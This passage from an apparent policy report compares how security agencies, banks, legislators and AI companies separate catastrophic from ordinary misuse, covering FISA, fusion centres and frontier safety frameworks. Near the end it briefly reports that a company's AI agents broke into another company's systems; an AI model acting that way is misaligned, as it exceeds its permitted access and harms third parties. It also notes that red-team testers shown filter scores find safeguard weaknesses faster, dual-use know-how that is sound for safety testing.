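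The arrangement kept the police in charge. Statewatch's *MI5* describes how the Home Secretary made the head of the National Criminal Intelligence Service (NCIS) the coordinator of MI5's crime work. Police forces requested MI5's help with operations through him, and some MI5 staff were seconded to NCIS. In July 1999 Jack Straw, then Home Secretary, told Parliament that MI5 would generally support NCIS, the National Crime Squad, police forces and customs (Hansard, 1999). Critics still worried that a secret service with a role in ordinary crime would become a secret police force.

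MI5 gave up its work on organised crime in 2006 to concentrate on terrorism, which had taken more and more of its staff since 2001. Suicide bombers had killed 52 people in London the previous July. On 1 April 2006, under the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005*, the new Serious Organised Crime Agency replaced the National Criminal Intelligence Service and the National Crime Squad in the statute governing MI5. The police therefore lost MI5's help just as they gained a larger specialist agency, so a rise or fall in organised crime afterwards would be weak evidence of what MI5 had contributed.

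Parliament never repealed MI5's function of supporting the police against serious crime. It was still in the text in force in May 2024, nearly two decades after MI5 stopped doing that work, with the National Crime Agency named in place of its predecessors. A law can allow an intelligence service to help with everyday crime, but the service's managers still have to find the staff, and they will consider the terrorism caseload first.

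Lending specialists to the police may make sense in a quiet period, provided the police don't come to depend on them. MI5's withdrawal did less harm than it might have because detectives had kept responsibility for the cases.

### A British merger

The British government wants to combine counterterrorism policing and organised crime work permanently. In January 2026 ministers announced a National Police Service for England and Wales, which the press called the "British FBI". It would merge the National Crime Agency, the regional organised crime units and Counter Terrorism Policing, a national network led by London's Metropolitan Police. It would also take over police helicopters and national roads policing, according to The Independent's *'British FBI' to tackle national crime in major police overhaul*. The merger would not include MI5.

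Supporters argue that the threats overlap and that small forces can't afford the expertise. Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, said the police would be "far more capable as one national security system", as The Independent's *New 'British FBI' team to tackle terrorism and gang crime* reports. Graeme Biggar, head of the National Crime Agency, wanted a single body to deal with organised crime, fraud, terrorism and online threats more coherently. The heads of the main agencies jointly called the existing system "messy and complex", according to The Week's *How the 'British FBI' will work*.

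Doubts about the merger concern its link with local policing. Chris Philp, the shadow home secretary, said that more top-down reorganisation could undermine efforts to catch criminals. Police chiefs who support the merger raised a related worry. They said in a joint statement, quoted by Knight in *'British FBI' to tackle terrorism, fraud and gang crime*, that success depends on strong connections with local policing, because neighbourhood officers' relationships and knowledge help to disrupt terrorism. Some of the American plots in *Building on Clues* first came to light through local police, which supports the chiefs' point.

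In one respect the plan creates a new separation, because terrorism and fraud would share an organisation while burglary and phone theft would go to local units. The Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026), published on 18 November, describes about 200 of these units as the foundation of the system, with specialist services above them and the National Police Service at the top. A local officer who noticed something odd would have to pass it up through these layers.

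The announcement gave no starting date for the national service, which ministers have said they will build in stages. McNicholls Vale (2026) reported in June, in *North Wales Police fear identity loss in UK national police overhaul*, that the service would begin in 2027 and that members of a local police panel feared the wider changes would overlook existing partnerships. Two days before the Home Office announcement, Shaw (2026) was still asking, in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform*, whether ministers would accept the upheaval and upfront costs of the wider reform or give in to opposition.

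The FBI's experience suggests a risk that neither side has stressed much. After an attack, the head of a body responsible for both fraud and terrorism will be under great pressure to move fraud investigators to terrorism. At present a chief constable can lend detectives after an attack, but the National Crime Agency's fraud staff work for someone else. The merger would remove that obstacle, which would help in an emergency but could also keep investigators away from fraud for a long time, as happened at the FBI after September 2001.

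### The Secret Service

The US Secret Service has combined two missions for more than a century. It was founded in 1865 to fight counterfeiting and began guarding presidents after William McKinley was assassinated in 1901. Today it also investigates other financial crime. The rare threat it guards against, an attack on a leader, is grave but not a mass-casualty threat, so the comparison is only partial.

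On 13 July 2024 a gunman on a roof shot at Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, wounding him and killing a man in the crowd. Four former law enforcement and national security officials then reviewed the Secret Service for the Department of Homeland Security, carrying out 58 long interviews and collecting more than 7,000 documents (Deseret News, 2024). They warned that without reform "another Butler can and will happen again" (Barr, 2024). They advised the agency to narrow its mission to protection and to consider reducing or ending its other law enforcement work, including financial investigations.

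The case for that advice seems to be mainly about attention. An agency whose leaders think only about protection should plan for it better, and agents without fraud cases waiting can train more. But it isn't clear that fraud work caused the specific failures at Butler. WHYY's *Panel looking into Trump assassination attempt says Secret Service needs 'fundamental reform'* lists poor communications, the failure to secure the building the gunman used, and a failure to understand the particular risks facing Trump. An agency with no financial investigators could have made all of these mistakes. The panel's complaint about a culture of doing "more with less" supports the argument better, because ending one mission would free people for the other.

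The U.S. Secret Service (2024) promised in its official reply to examine the recommendations and said that it had already improved its readiness. It has long argued that it should keep both missions because new agents learn to interview suspects and work with local police by investigating crimes, and because its field offices provide extra people when protective work requires them. In a 2020 review, GAO reported that most of the 40 current and former agents it interviewed thought investigations did not harm protection, but over half said they had sometimes had to work on investigations during temporary protective assignments.

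The argument about extra people is strong. A presidential campaign adds candidates and rallies to protect for some months every four years. An agency that only did protection would have to employ enough agents for the busiest month, or borrow people from other departments who weren't trained in protection. Financial investigations give the extra agents useful work between campaigns, and many of these cases can wait until after an election. This arrangement works much less well when the everyday work is also urgent, such as when a fraudster is still emptying a victim's account.

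The agency has never had protection as its only job, so nobody can tell from its history whether it would protect leaders better if it did. The panel's advice and the agency's defence are therefore both expert judgements about how organisations behave.

### Banks and the financing of weapons

Governments gave banks their second mission. Banks already had staff and software for detecting money laundering in 2012, when the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the rules in this area, added the financing of weapons programmes to its standards. Since 2020, the standards have also required banks to assess their own exposure to such financing.

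Much of the work is checking names. The bank's software compares customers and the parties to payments with lists of sanctioned people and companies. Because many people share a name and many names have several spellings, it also compares birth dates, aliases and passport numbers. When it finds a possible match, an employee consults company registers and other records to see whether they are the same person or company. If so, the bank freezes the assets and informs the authorities. The matching produces many false positives, and FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) reports that countries complained about them.

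A list is no help against a buyer who isn't on it or who uses a front company. Banks look for these buyers with the methods they use against money launderers. They check who owns a company and whether its payments make sense for its business, and they report anything suspicious to the national financial intelligence unit, which may combine the report with others and pass it to the police or customs. As in the Khan case, though, each purchase can look lawful, and the sums are often small.

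A case from the United Arab Emirates shows how little money an illicit export scheme can involve. In 2021 a licensing official at the country's nuclear regulator noticed conflicting documents in a company's application to export about $25,000 worth of inverters, electrical equipment with civilian and military uses. The supposed seller mainly traded in nuts. Investigators found that the company was a front for a buyer in a high-risk country. The three bank accounts they froze held about $9,500 in total, and few banks would have examined accounts of that size closely.

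Banks' records are more useful once a specialist has named a suspect. In 2017 Canadian police told the country's financial intelligence unit that they suspected an electronics company of shipping controlled circuits. The unit had reports showing that the company's payments resembled known laundering schemes involving Russia and Eastern Europe. The unit's disclosures gave the police new suspects and led to another investigation. French officials went further in a similar case by naming a person and several companies in a "call for vigilance" to banks, which then reported what they knew.

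US agencies have tried to make this routine. In 2022 they sent banks a list of goods that Russia might try to buy, described suspicious payment patterns and asked banks to include a specific key term in any related report. A second alert in 2023 covered the evasion of export controls worldwide. Banks filed more reports under the Russian term, mainly because the controls on Russia were broader and the payments easier to recognise. Bank employees evidently do better with specific instructions than with a general duty to look out for weapons programmes.

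FATF (2025) reported that only 16% of the countries assessed had shown high or substantial effectiveness in applying UN financial sanctions against weapons programmes. The share was 45% among its own 38 members and 10% among the 156 members of its regional partner bodies. Just over half the countries have laws that fully or largely comply with the rule, so many governments have written the duty into law without applying it effectively.

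FATF's explanations include low awareness, limited expertise and a shortage of money, especially in smaller countries. Many countries don't treat weapons financing as a crime, nearly a third did not mention suspicion reports as a way of detecting it, and companies said they got little feedback on the reports they filed. This is consistent with a rare mission getting less attention than a frequent one. But the task force didn't measure how bank staff divided their time, and a separate team with the same information might also have missed the front companies.

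The 16% figure is also fairly narrow, because it concerns sanctions lists that covered only North Korea when the report appeared. TRT World's *FATF deadlock shows Iran caught between 'resistance axis' and economic peril* reports that UN sanctions on Iran took effect again that autumn. A country could apply the lists perfectly and still miss a middleman who isn't on them. North Korea has also continued to develop missiles through almost 20 years of sanctions.

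North Korea also pays for its weapons with ordinary crime. In February 2025 it stole $1.5 billion from ByBit, a cryptocurrency company. The company's security staff were dealing with a theft that a weapons specialist would see as income for a nuclear programme. Staff who deal with hacked accounts and stolen funds are most likely to see such money first, so it would make little sense to take all work on weapons financing away from them.

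Banks pay for the screening themselves, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to do it. In October 2026 the US Treasury warned that it could, at any time and without notice, target foreign banks that deal with sanctioned Iranian banks, according to The National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions*. Losing access to dollars could ruin a bank, so a missed match can harm the bank as well as the public. However, the penalty encourages banks to avoid sanctioned customers, not necessarily to help investigators find a weapons programme. A bank that closes a suspicious account may avoid punishment even if the customer opens another one elsewhere.

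### When one mission displaces the other

The FBI and MI5 each moved staff from crime to counterterrorism after a major attack at home. Managers could do this quickly because an investigator or surveillance officer can work on a gang one month and a terrorist cell the next. A nuclear physicist is harder to reassign to bank fraud, and can't be replaced by a fraud analyst. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort suggests that workers will put more effort into measurable tasks, but it assumes that they respond to measured results. After September 2001, FBI managers had a direct order about terrorism and good reason to fear blame for a missed lead.

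Without a recent attack, agencies are under pressure to favour common cases over rare ones. Even in an FBI devoted to counterterrorism, field divisions had to be asked in 2008 to make their WMD coordinators full-time. The coordinators' work probably came up too rarely to compete with the bureau's other terrorism cases, most of which involved guns and explosives. An agency can therefore give counterterrorism ample resources and still neglect the worst threats, so a dedicated post or budget is more useful if it is reserved for a particular threat.

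Moving too many people off everyday crime can also weaken the work against mass-casualty threats. In 2020 an agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration was posing as a drug and weapons trafficker when a man offered him nuclear material. Thai authorities helped seize samples, and an American laboratory found uranium and weapons-grade plutonium in them. The man pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to traffic nuclear material and to drug and weapons charges. The supposed buyer, an Iranian general, was part of the sting, so the case doesn't prove there was a real customer. But the seller approached the agent because he took him for an ordinary criminal, and an agency that had stopped investigating drugs would have had nobody in that position.

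## The legal record on sharing information and powers

An FBI director can reassign hundreds of agents from crime to counterterrorism by order. Legal powers are harder to transfer, because democracies let intelligence services do things that ordinary detectives may not.

To search a suspect's home, US detectives must normally show a judge probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a particular crime. The suspect usually learns of the search, and if the case goes to trial, a defence lawyer can challenge it in open court. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 set different rules for electronic surveillance to gather foreign intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judge hears only the government's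 side, and most targets never learn of the surveillance.

These rules suit intelligence work, in which officers want to know what a foreign government or terrorist group is planning and may never take anyone to court. But if detectives could use the same powers in a burglary case, they would have little reason to apply for an ordinary warrant, and defendants would find it much harder to contest the evidence. Americans had a recent example of the danger in 1978, because a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church had documented how the FBI spied on civil rights leaders and anti-war protesters in the name of security.

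The gap in the standard of proof is narrower for Americans than for foreigners. FISA lets the government treat an American as a foreign agent mainly for conduct that is or may be a crime, such as spying or preparing a terrorist attack. The larger differences are secrecy and the defendant's limited chance to see how the government obtained the evidence.

### The American wall

FISA originally required an official to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence. The text left open what should happen if investigators also wanted a prosecution. In 1980 a federal appeals court heard the case of David Truong, who had passed US diplomatic papers to Vietnam. It ruled that the government could spy on him without a warrant only while its "primary purpose" was intelligence, and that prosecutors could not use what agents collected after the case had become mainly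 criminal. The surveillance predated FISA, but other courts and Justice Department lawyers came to apply the same test to the new law.

The test gave officials a reason to keep prosecutors away from intelligence cases. If a prosecutor had worked closely with the agents, a defence lawyer could argue that the real purpose had been criminal and ask the judge to throw out the evidence. Justice Department officials worried about this in 1994 during the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. Ames pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on the question.

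In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued written procedures that required FBI agents working on an intelligence case to tell the Justice Department's Criminal Division when they found facts that reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could give advice that kept a future prosecution possible, but they could not direct or control the investigation.

The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that officials had misunderstood and misapplied these procedures almost immediately. The Justice Department office that took surveillance applications to the FISA court began controlling what information went to prosecutors, although the procedures gave it no such role. The procedures covered only contacts between agents and prosecutors, yet the FBI put up barriers between its own intelligence and criminal agents, even within one squad. Many agents came to believe they couldn't share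 anything from FISA surveillance with criminal investigators. Some thought this applied to all intelligence, including CIA reports unrelated to FISA.

Agents had good reasons to be cautious about sharing information. In 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 FISA applications, and the FISA court began requiring staff to certify in writing that they understood the limits on sharing. Agents could get into trouble with a federal court for sharing too much but were unlikely to face complaints for sharing too little.

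The confusion affected the search for one of the hijackers. In late August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar had entered the United States. A New York agent investigating the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* asked to join the search, but an analyst at headquarters told him that a criminal investigator could not take part. The job went to an intelligence agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to complete it. The Commission found that the rules would have allowed the *Cole* agent to search, because al-Mihdhar was of interest in that case and the National Security Agency had already cleared its information for criminal investigators. Nobody can know whether the *Cole* agent would have found al-Mihdhar in the two weeks before the attacks.

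The Patriot Act of October 2001 required intelligence to be only "a significant purpose" of surveillance rather than "the purpose", so prosecution could now be the main aim. It also expressly allowed intelligence and law enforcement officers to coordinate. In May 2002, the FISA court tried to keep part of the old separation by barring prosecutors from directing intelligence cases. The government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which had heard no cases since Congress created it in 1978.

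The appeal court ruled for the government in November 2002 (*In re Sealed Case*). It concluded that FISA had never required the wall, because the 1978 definition of foreign intelligence already covered evidence of crimes such as espionage and terrorism. Under the amended law, the government could use FISA if it had a realistic option of dealing with the target other than by prosecution. It still could not use FISA to investigate ordinary crimes unrelated to foreign intelligence.

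But the court said agents could treat an ordinary crime that forms part of a plot like the attack itself. Its example was a bank robbery by international terrorists to pay for a bomb. The men in the Los Angeles plot robbed petrol stations to fund their plans, although FISA would also require a link to a foreign power or an international terrorist group. The ruling suits cases in which evidence crosses between the two tracks. However, the government was the only party to the appeal, and civil liberties groups could only submit written arguments, so there was no losing party to take the case further.

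### Section 702 and searches of data already collected

The old wall limited who could talk to whom, but more recent disputes are about who may search a database. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The FISA court reviews the general procedures once a year, and US communications companies must then hand over the messages. The anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

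When a target writes to someone in the United States, that message also enters the database. The FBI can search it for an American's communications without showing a court probable cause, as KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains. This could let an agent avoid the warrant rules without having targeted the American. The law therefore restricts FBI searches in particular, and since 2024 it has barred the bureau from searching solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions such as a threat to life.

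The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, which suggests that its habits have changed a great deal. These totals cover only the searches the bureau counted. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article critical of the programme, relays press reports that a secret court ruling faulted agencies for using filter tools to retrieve Americans' messages without logging a search. If the reports are accurate, the true number of searches is unknown.

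Congress let section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. Under the law, existing court approvals remain valid until they expire, and the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, says the current one expires in March 2027. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo refused during a similar gap in 2008, and the court ruled that the order still applied. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

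Supporters want to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, while civil liberties groups want a separate debate and a warrant rule for searches of Americans' data. Congress had not settled this by late November. If it does nothing by March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. The government could not realistically prepare some 350,000 applications, and many of the targets may not be agents of a foreign power anyway.

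### Germany's conditions for exchange

German law starts from the principle that domestic intelligence and policing should be separate. The Nazi secret police, the Gestapo, had combined spying with powers of arrest, and in April 1949 the Western Allies told the drafters of West Germany's constitution that the country's domestic intelligence service must have no police authority. In a judgment of 24 April 2013, the Federal Constitutional Court gave its main answer to the separate question of whether the intelligence service and the police could share files.

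The case concerned a counter-terrorism database that federal and state police shared with the intelligence services under a 2006 law. An officer who looked up a name and found a match could see basic details, such as an address, and which authority held the file. The officer could see more sensitive details, such as bank accounts or skill with explosives, only if that authority agreed, except in an emergency, when access was immediate.

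The judges held that the right to control one's personal data requires a separation of police and intelligence information. Intelligence services may collect data widely and on faint suspicion because they can't arrest anyone. If police could freely act on that data, they would escape the stricter rules for their own investigations. The two may therefore exchange data for possible police action only in exceptional cases, for a particularly weighty public interest and under clearly defined conditions. Preventing terrorism can count as such an interest.

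The court accepted the database's basic design because it mainly helped officials find out whom to ask. It rejected several details, including an unclear rule that covered mere contacts of suspects and a search by personal characteristics that would have shown the names of everyone who matched. It also required audits at least every two years and gave parliament until the end of 2014 to amend the law. In November 2020 the court struck down a later clause that let authorities mine the database for criminal investigations without a sufficiently specific suspicion.

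The American ruling of 2002 rests mainly on the government's purpose, whereas the German court also considers how grave the harm is and how strong the facts are. This difference would matter for pooling warning signs about possible mass killers. A German intelligence service that already suspected someone could probably ask whether others held a file on that person. Comparing complete lists to find suspects, as in the earlier example of the chemical seller, the bank and the AI company, seems hard to reconcile with the two judgments.

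Germany's rules have not stopped its agencies from talking to each other. Police and intelligence officials repeatedly discussed Anis Amri at their joint counter-terrorism centre before he drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016 and killed 12 people. They misjudged how dangerous he was, a mistake a single agency could also have made.

### A power for terrorism and its use against drugs

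Critics of broad security powers often warn of function creep, in which powers granted to fight a grave threat are used against lesser offences. US court statistics provide an unusually long record of one example. The Patriot Act wrote into federal law a type of warrant that lets agents search a place and tell the owner later. A judge must agree there is a good reason for the delay. Under the statute, as published by Justia, agents must normally give notice within 30 days, and extensions should normally last no more than 90 days.

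The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, counts only 47 such searches between September 2001 and April 2003. In the year to September 2010 there were 3,970 requests, of which 3,034 concerned drugs and 37 concerned terrorism. By 2013 the total had risen to 11,129 requests, of which 51 (about 0.5%) concerned terrorism.

The power is still used mostly in drug cases. U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* records 16,987 requests for warrants in the year to September 2023, of which judges refused 73. Drug offences accounted for 72% of warrants, the same share as in 2019, while fraud accounted for 6% and weapons for 5%. The 2023 total excludes 9,328 requests for extensions, which EFF's totals for earlier years seem to include, so the increase since 2013 is probably larger than it looks.

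The use of sneak-and-peek searches in drug cases may not be function creep. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which criticises these searches, acknowledged that they existed before the Patriot Act. Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* notes that the act made them available for all federal offences, so drug investigators were using the power as Congress wrote it. Investigators also needed a judge's approval, which makes the power less worrying than a secret intelligence search.

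The figures are better evidence of what happens when politicians argue for a power on grounds of terrorism but do not legally limit it to terrorism. Investigators have far more drug cases than terrorism cases, and will use a helpful method wherever the law allows. If Congress created a power to combat catastrophic misuse of AI, investigators would probably use it mostly against fraudsters and hackers, unless the law restricted it to named threats.

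Local habits also seem to have a large effect. Five of the 94 federal court districts that reported requests together received a quarter of all applications in 2023. Oregon was one of them, with about 1,000 applications, and the threat there is unlikely to have been so much greater than in most of the country.

### The Senate's review of fusion centres

Fusion centres spread across the United States after 2001 to help agencies pool threat information despite the old barriers between them. State and local governments run them with federal grants and some federal staff. In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year inquiry into what the federal government was getting for its money.

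The investigators read all 610 draft intelligence reports that Department of Homeland Security staff at the centres filed from April 2009 through April 2010. The department never published 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules that protect civil liberties. One draft described a leaflet in which a motorcycle club advised its members on how to behave when police stopped them. A reviewer in Washington pointed out that the constitution protects such advice.

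The department published 386 unclassified reports, but only 94 had any connection to terrorism. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. They also found that the department could not say how much it had spent on the centres, with estimates for 2003 to 2011 ranging from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

The department called the findings out of date, inaccurate and misleading, and complained that the investigators had refused to look at relevant data. The National Fusion Center Association, which represents the centres, argued that the inquiry had misunderstood their work. It said reports to Washington were only a small part of that work, which also included passing federal warnings to local police and supporting investigations.

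The reply is partly persuasive. The sample was more than two years old when the report came out, and a centre with an urgent lead would probably call the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force instead of drafting a report for Homeland Security. Real plots are also rare. Strom and colleagues counted about eight a year nationwide, so a 13-month sample with no successes is weak evidence that the centres could never produce one.

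The 292 published reports that had no connection to terrorism are harder to explain away. Many centres had openly widened their mission to all crimes and natural disasters, which gave their staff daily work. That may have been a sensible use of local money, but Congress had meant its funding for counterterrorism. The centres' defenders offered examples of useful work but no comparable count.

### Obstacles to sharing warnings about AI misuse

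The American wall was a problem inside government. With AI, private companies hold much of the evidence, so a warning may have to pass between an intelligence service, several competing companies and the police. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and government would share classified information, and describes several legal obstacles.

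Secrecy blocks much of what the government could tell companies. An intelligence service may know which toxin a terrorist group wants, while the engineers who design an AI model's safeguards have to guess because they lack the security clearances needed to be told. Clearances take a long time and generally go only to US citizens, and many employees at AI companies are not citizens. Classified material also requires secure rooms and computers. Hersman therefore expects only a small core of cleared experts, with occasional briefings for others.

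Export controls create the opposite problem. If a company's testers find that a model gives accurate help with a weapon, their report may contain controlled technical information. Sending it to a foreign partner, or even showing it to a foreign colleague in the same American office, may count as an export that requires a licence. Hersman points out that a company can face civil penalties and criminal liability for sharing such findings, which makes it safer to keep quiet.

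A report to a US official in the United States is not normally an export. The legal risk is greater when a company warns a competitor or a foreign safety institute, which may face the same dangerous user the next day. Companies also have reason to worry about how the government will respond if they report bad news. According to Hersman, trust was low after the government used an export-control order in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models for more than two weeks.

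Competition law is another reason for caution. Rivals can usually exchange facts about an attacker, but if they also agree to refuse a type of customer or delay a product, a regulator might suspect a cartel. US competition authorities said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. Hersman thinks a central body could reduce the remaining risk by pooling anonymous data, so companies would not see each other's records.

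User privacy is a more basic difficulty. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may voluntarily give the government and lets customers sue over improper disclosure of their messages. It is not entirely clear how the law applies to conversations with an AI model. An emergency exception lets a provider disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury and that there is no time to wait. A 1 in 100,000 chance that a user is planning a mass killing would hardly meet that standard.

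For cyber threats, Congress removed many of these obstacles in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects a company from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack, or ways to defend against one, if the company follows the act's rules. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the act exempts this sharing from competition law, preserves legal privilege and keeps commercial information confidential. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

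An AI company could use these protections to report that an attacker was searching for flaws in a hospital's software. The protections would not normally cover a report about someone who had asked how to grow anthrax, because that is not a cyber threat. Companies therefore have much clearer legal protection for reporting common attacks than for reporting the rare ones that could kill the most people.

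Even the protection for cyber threats is temporary. As of early December 2026, the act was due to expire on 11 December. It had lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress revived it retroactively in February and extended it again in September. Retroactive protection is of limited use to a company lawyer who has to decide during a lapse whether to send a report.

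MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support a clause in the House defence bill that would extend the act through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who also objected to the chemical-security extension in 2023, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech. Industry groups say another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws in the age of AI, because it relies on the act's protections.

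### Rules that let separate tracks cooperate

A legislator who wanted two separate tracks to exchange information could start with a list of threats serious enough to justify it. US law has such a list for when prosecutors can use section 702 data as evidence against Americans. It covers national security cases and crimes involving death, kidnapping or attacks on critical infrastructure, but also "transnational crime", which could include a great deal of fraud. No court can review the Attorney General's decision that a case qualifies. A narrower list, or one that a judge applied, would give better protection against function creep.

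The law can also limit what the recipient does with the information. Under the 2015 cyber act, the government may use what companies share for cyber defence and to respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, including the use of a weapon of mass destruction. It may also use the information to prosecute some offences, such as identity theft. Hersman wants stricter limits that would prevent the use of shared AI data for law enforcement or regulatory punishment. Such a rule might persuade companies to report more, but it would need an exception for imminent danger so that officials could act on the data to arrest someone who is making a weapon. Without that exception, officials could be as unsure about what they may share as FBI agents were in 2001.

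Intelligence services can protect their sources by putting a tear line in a classified report. The text above the line might describe an intercepted call in which a group discusses a particular chemical. The text below it, which the service can give to people with a lower clearance or none, might only warn companies about questions on that chemical and a few related chemicals. This method takes little effort and doesn't require merging anything, but an engineer may need the missing details to distinguish a terrorist from a chemistry student.

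Audit logs help only if they record every search. An agent who looks up a neighbour or a former partner is easier to catch if the database automatically records the name, the time and the stated reason. If staff decide what counts as a search, as agencies reportedly did with their filter tools, auditors will find high compliance among the searches they can see. The audits that the German court required every two years also need people with enough time and clearance to read the logs, and legislators would have to pay for them.

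Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a power, but Congress has often missed its own deadlines. When the chemical-security programme expired in 2023, inspectors lost their powers at once. The lapse of section 702 did much less immediate damage because existing court approvals stayed valid. A law on sharing AI threat information could similarly keep protecting reports for, say, a year after it expires. Companies would then know their reports were protected while Congress debated renewal, although the grace period would also make it easier for Congress to delay.

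## How AI companies and AI laws divide catastrophic from ordinary misuse

Somebody has to decide which threats belong to which track before the two tracks can exchange warnings. The large AI companies made that decision in their own policies, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written versions of it into law. The companies' policies are more detailed than the laws, but outsiders can check very little of how those policies work.

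### Two sets of rules in one company

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy on severe risks built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. The company tests what a model can do before release, for example whether the model can solve problems a weapon-maker would face. If the model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards before releasing it. A model can therefore cross a threshold before anyone has misused it.

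OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. An internal group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. According to a critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the High level for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities triggers protection against theft of the model as well as measures against misuse by customers.

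Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company does nothing to reduce that risk. Anthropic defines some thresholds by the kind of attacker a model could help. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's CBRN programme.

Fraud has no such threshold. All three companies forbid it in their usage policies, which they enforce against individual accounts once the model is in use. A company that finds a romance scammer will normally close the account and keep selling the model. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

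| | Ordinary misuse | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A user breaks the rules | A model reaches a capability threshold |
| Usual response | Warning or account ban | Extra safeguards before release |
| Filters | General detection systems | Additional filters for particular weapons or attacks |
| Access | Open to customers until a ban | Some abilities reserved for vetted users |
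| Who decides | Staff who review accounts | Senior safety staff and company leaders |

Government testing also concentrates on catastrophic misuse. Anthropic has worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes showing these testers the scores that the company's filters assigned to their attempts. Testers who can see which wordings score lower can find weaknesses much faster than testers who see only refusals.

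However, companies use the same customer accounts and conversation logs to deal with both catastrophic and ordinary misuse, and the final sanction against a user is a ban in both cases. OpenAI's usage policies cover weapons development alongside threats, harassment and other illicit activity, and the company enforces them all through one process of automated detection and human review. Companies have therefore separated catastrophic from ordinary misuse much more in their decisions about models than in their decisions about users.

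Companies also draw the line between catastrophic and ordinary misuse in different places. Google DeepMind counts harmful manipulation as a severe misuse risk, along with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, according to the outside summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI apparently treats the same threat as ordinary in one document and as systemic in another. It moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for advanced models singles out the same four risks, so the law probably explains the difference.

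The thresholds are open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level for biology and chemistry could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them. Of 1,000 novices who wanted to build a weapon, probably none would succeed under the first interpretation, while all would under the second.

A threshold can still constrain a company. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls Astra. The company paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The threshold was not the only reason for the pause, because OpenAI's own agents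 had just broken into another company's systems. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework, which it can do without anyone's permission. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, as the news site Semafor reported, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

### A filter built with nuclear specialists

The clearest case of a specialist filter is the one Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal and runs the Nuclear Emergency Support Team. Anthropic could read its customers' conversations but did not know which technical details would matter to a bomb-maker. The NNSA's scientists did, but much of their knowledge is restricted data that they can't share with a software company.

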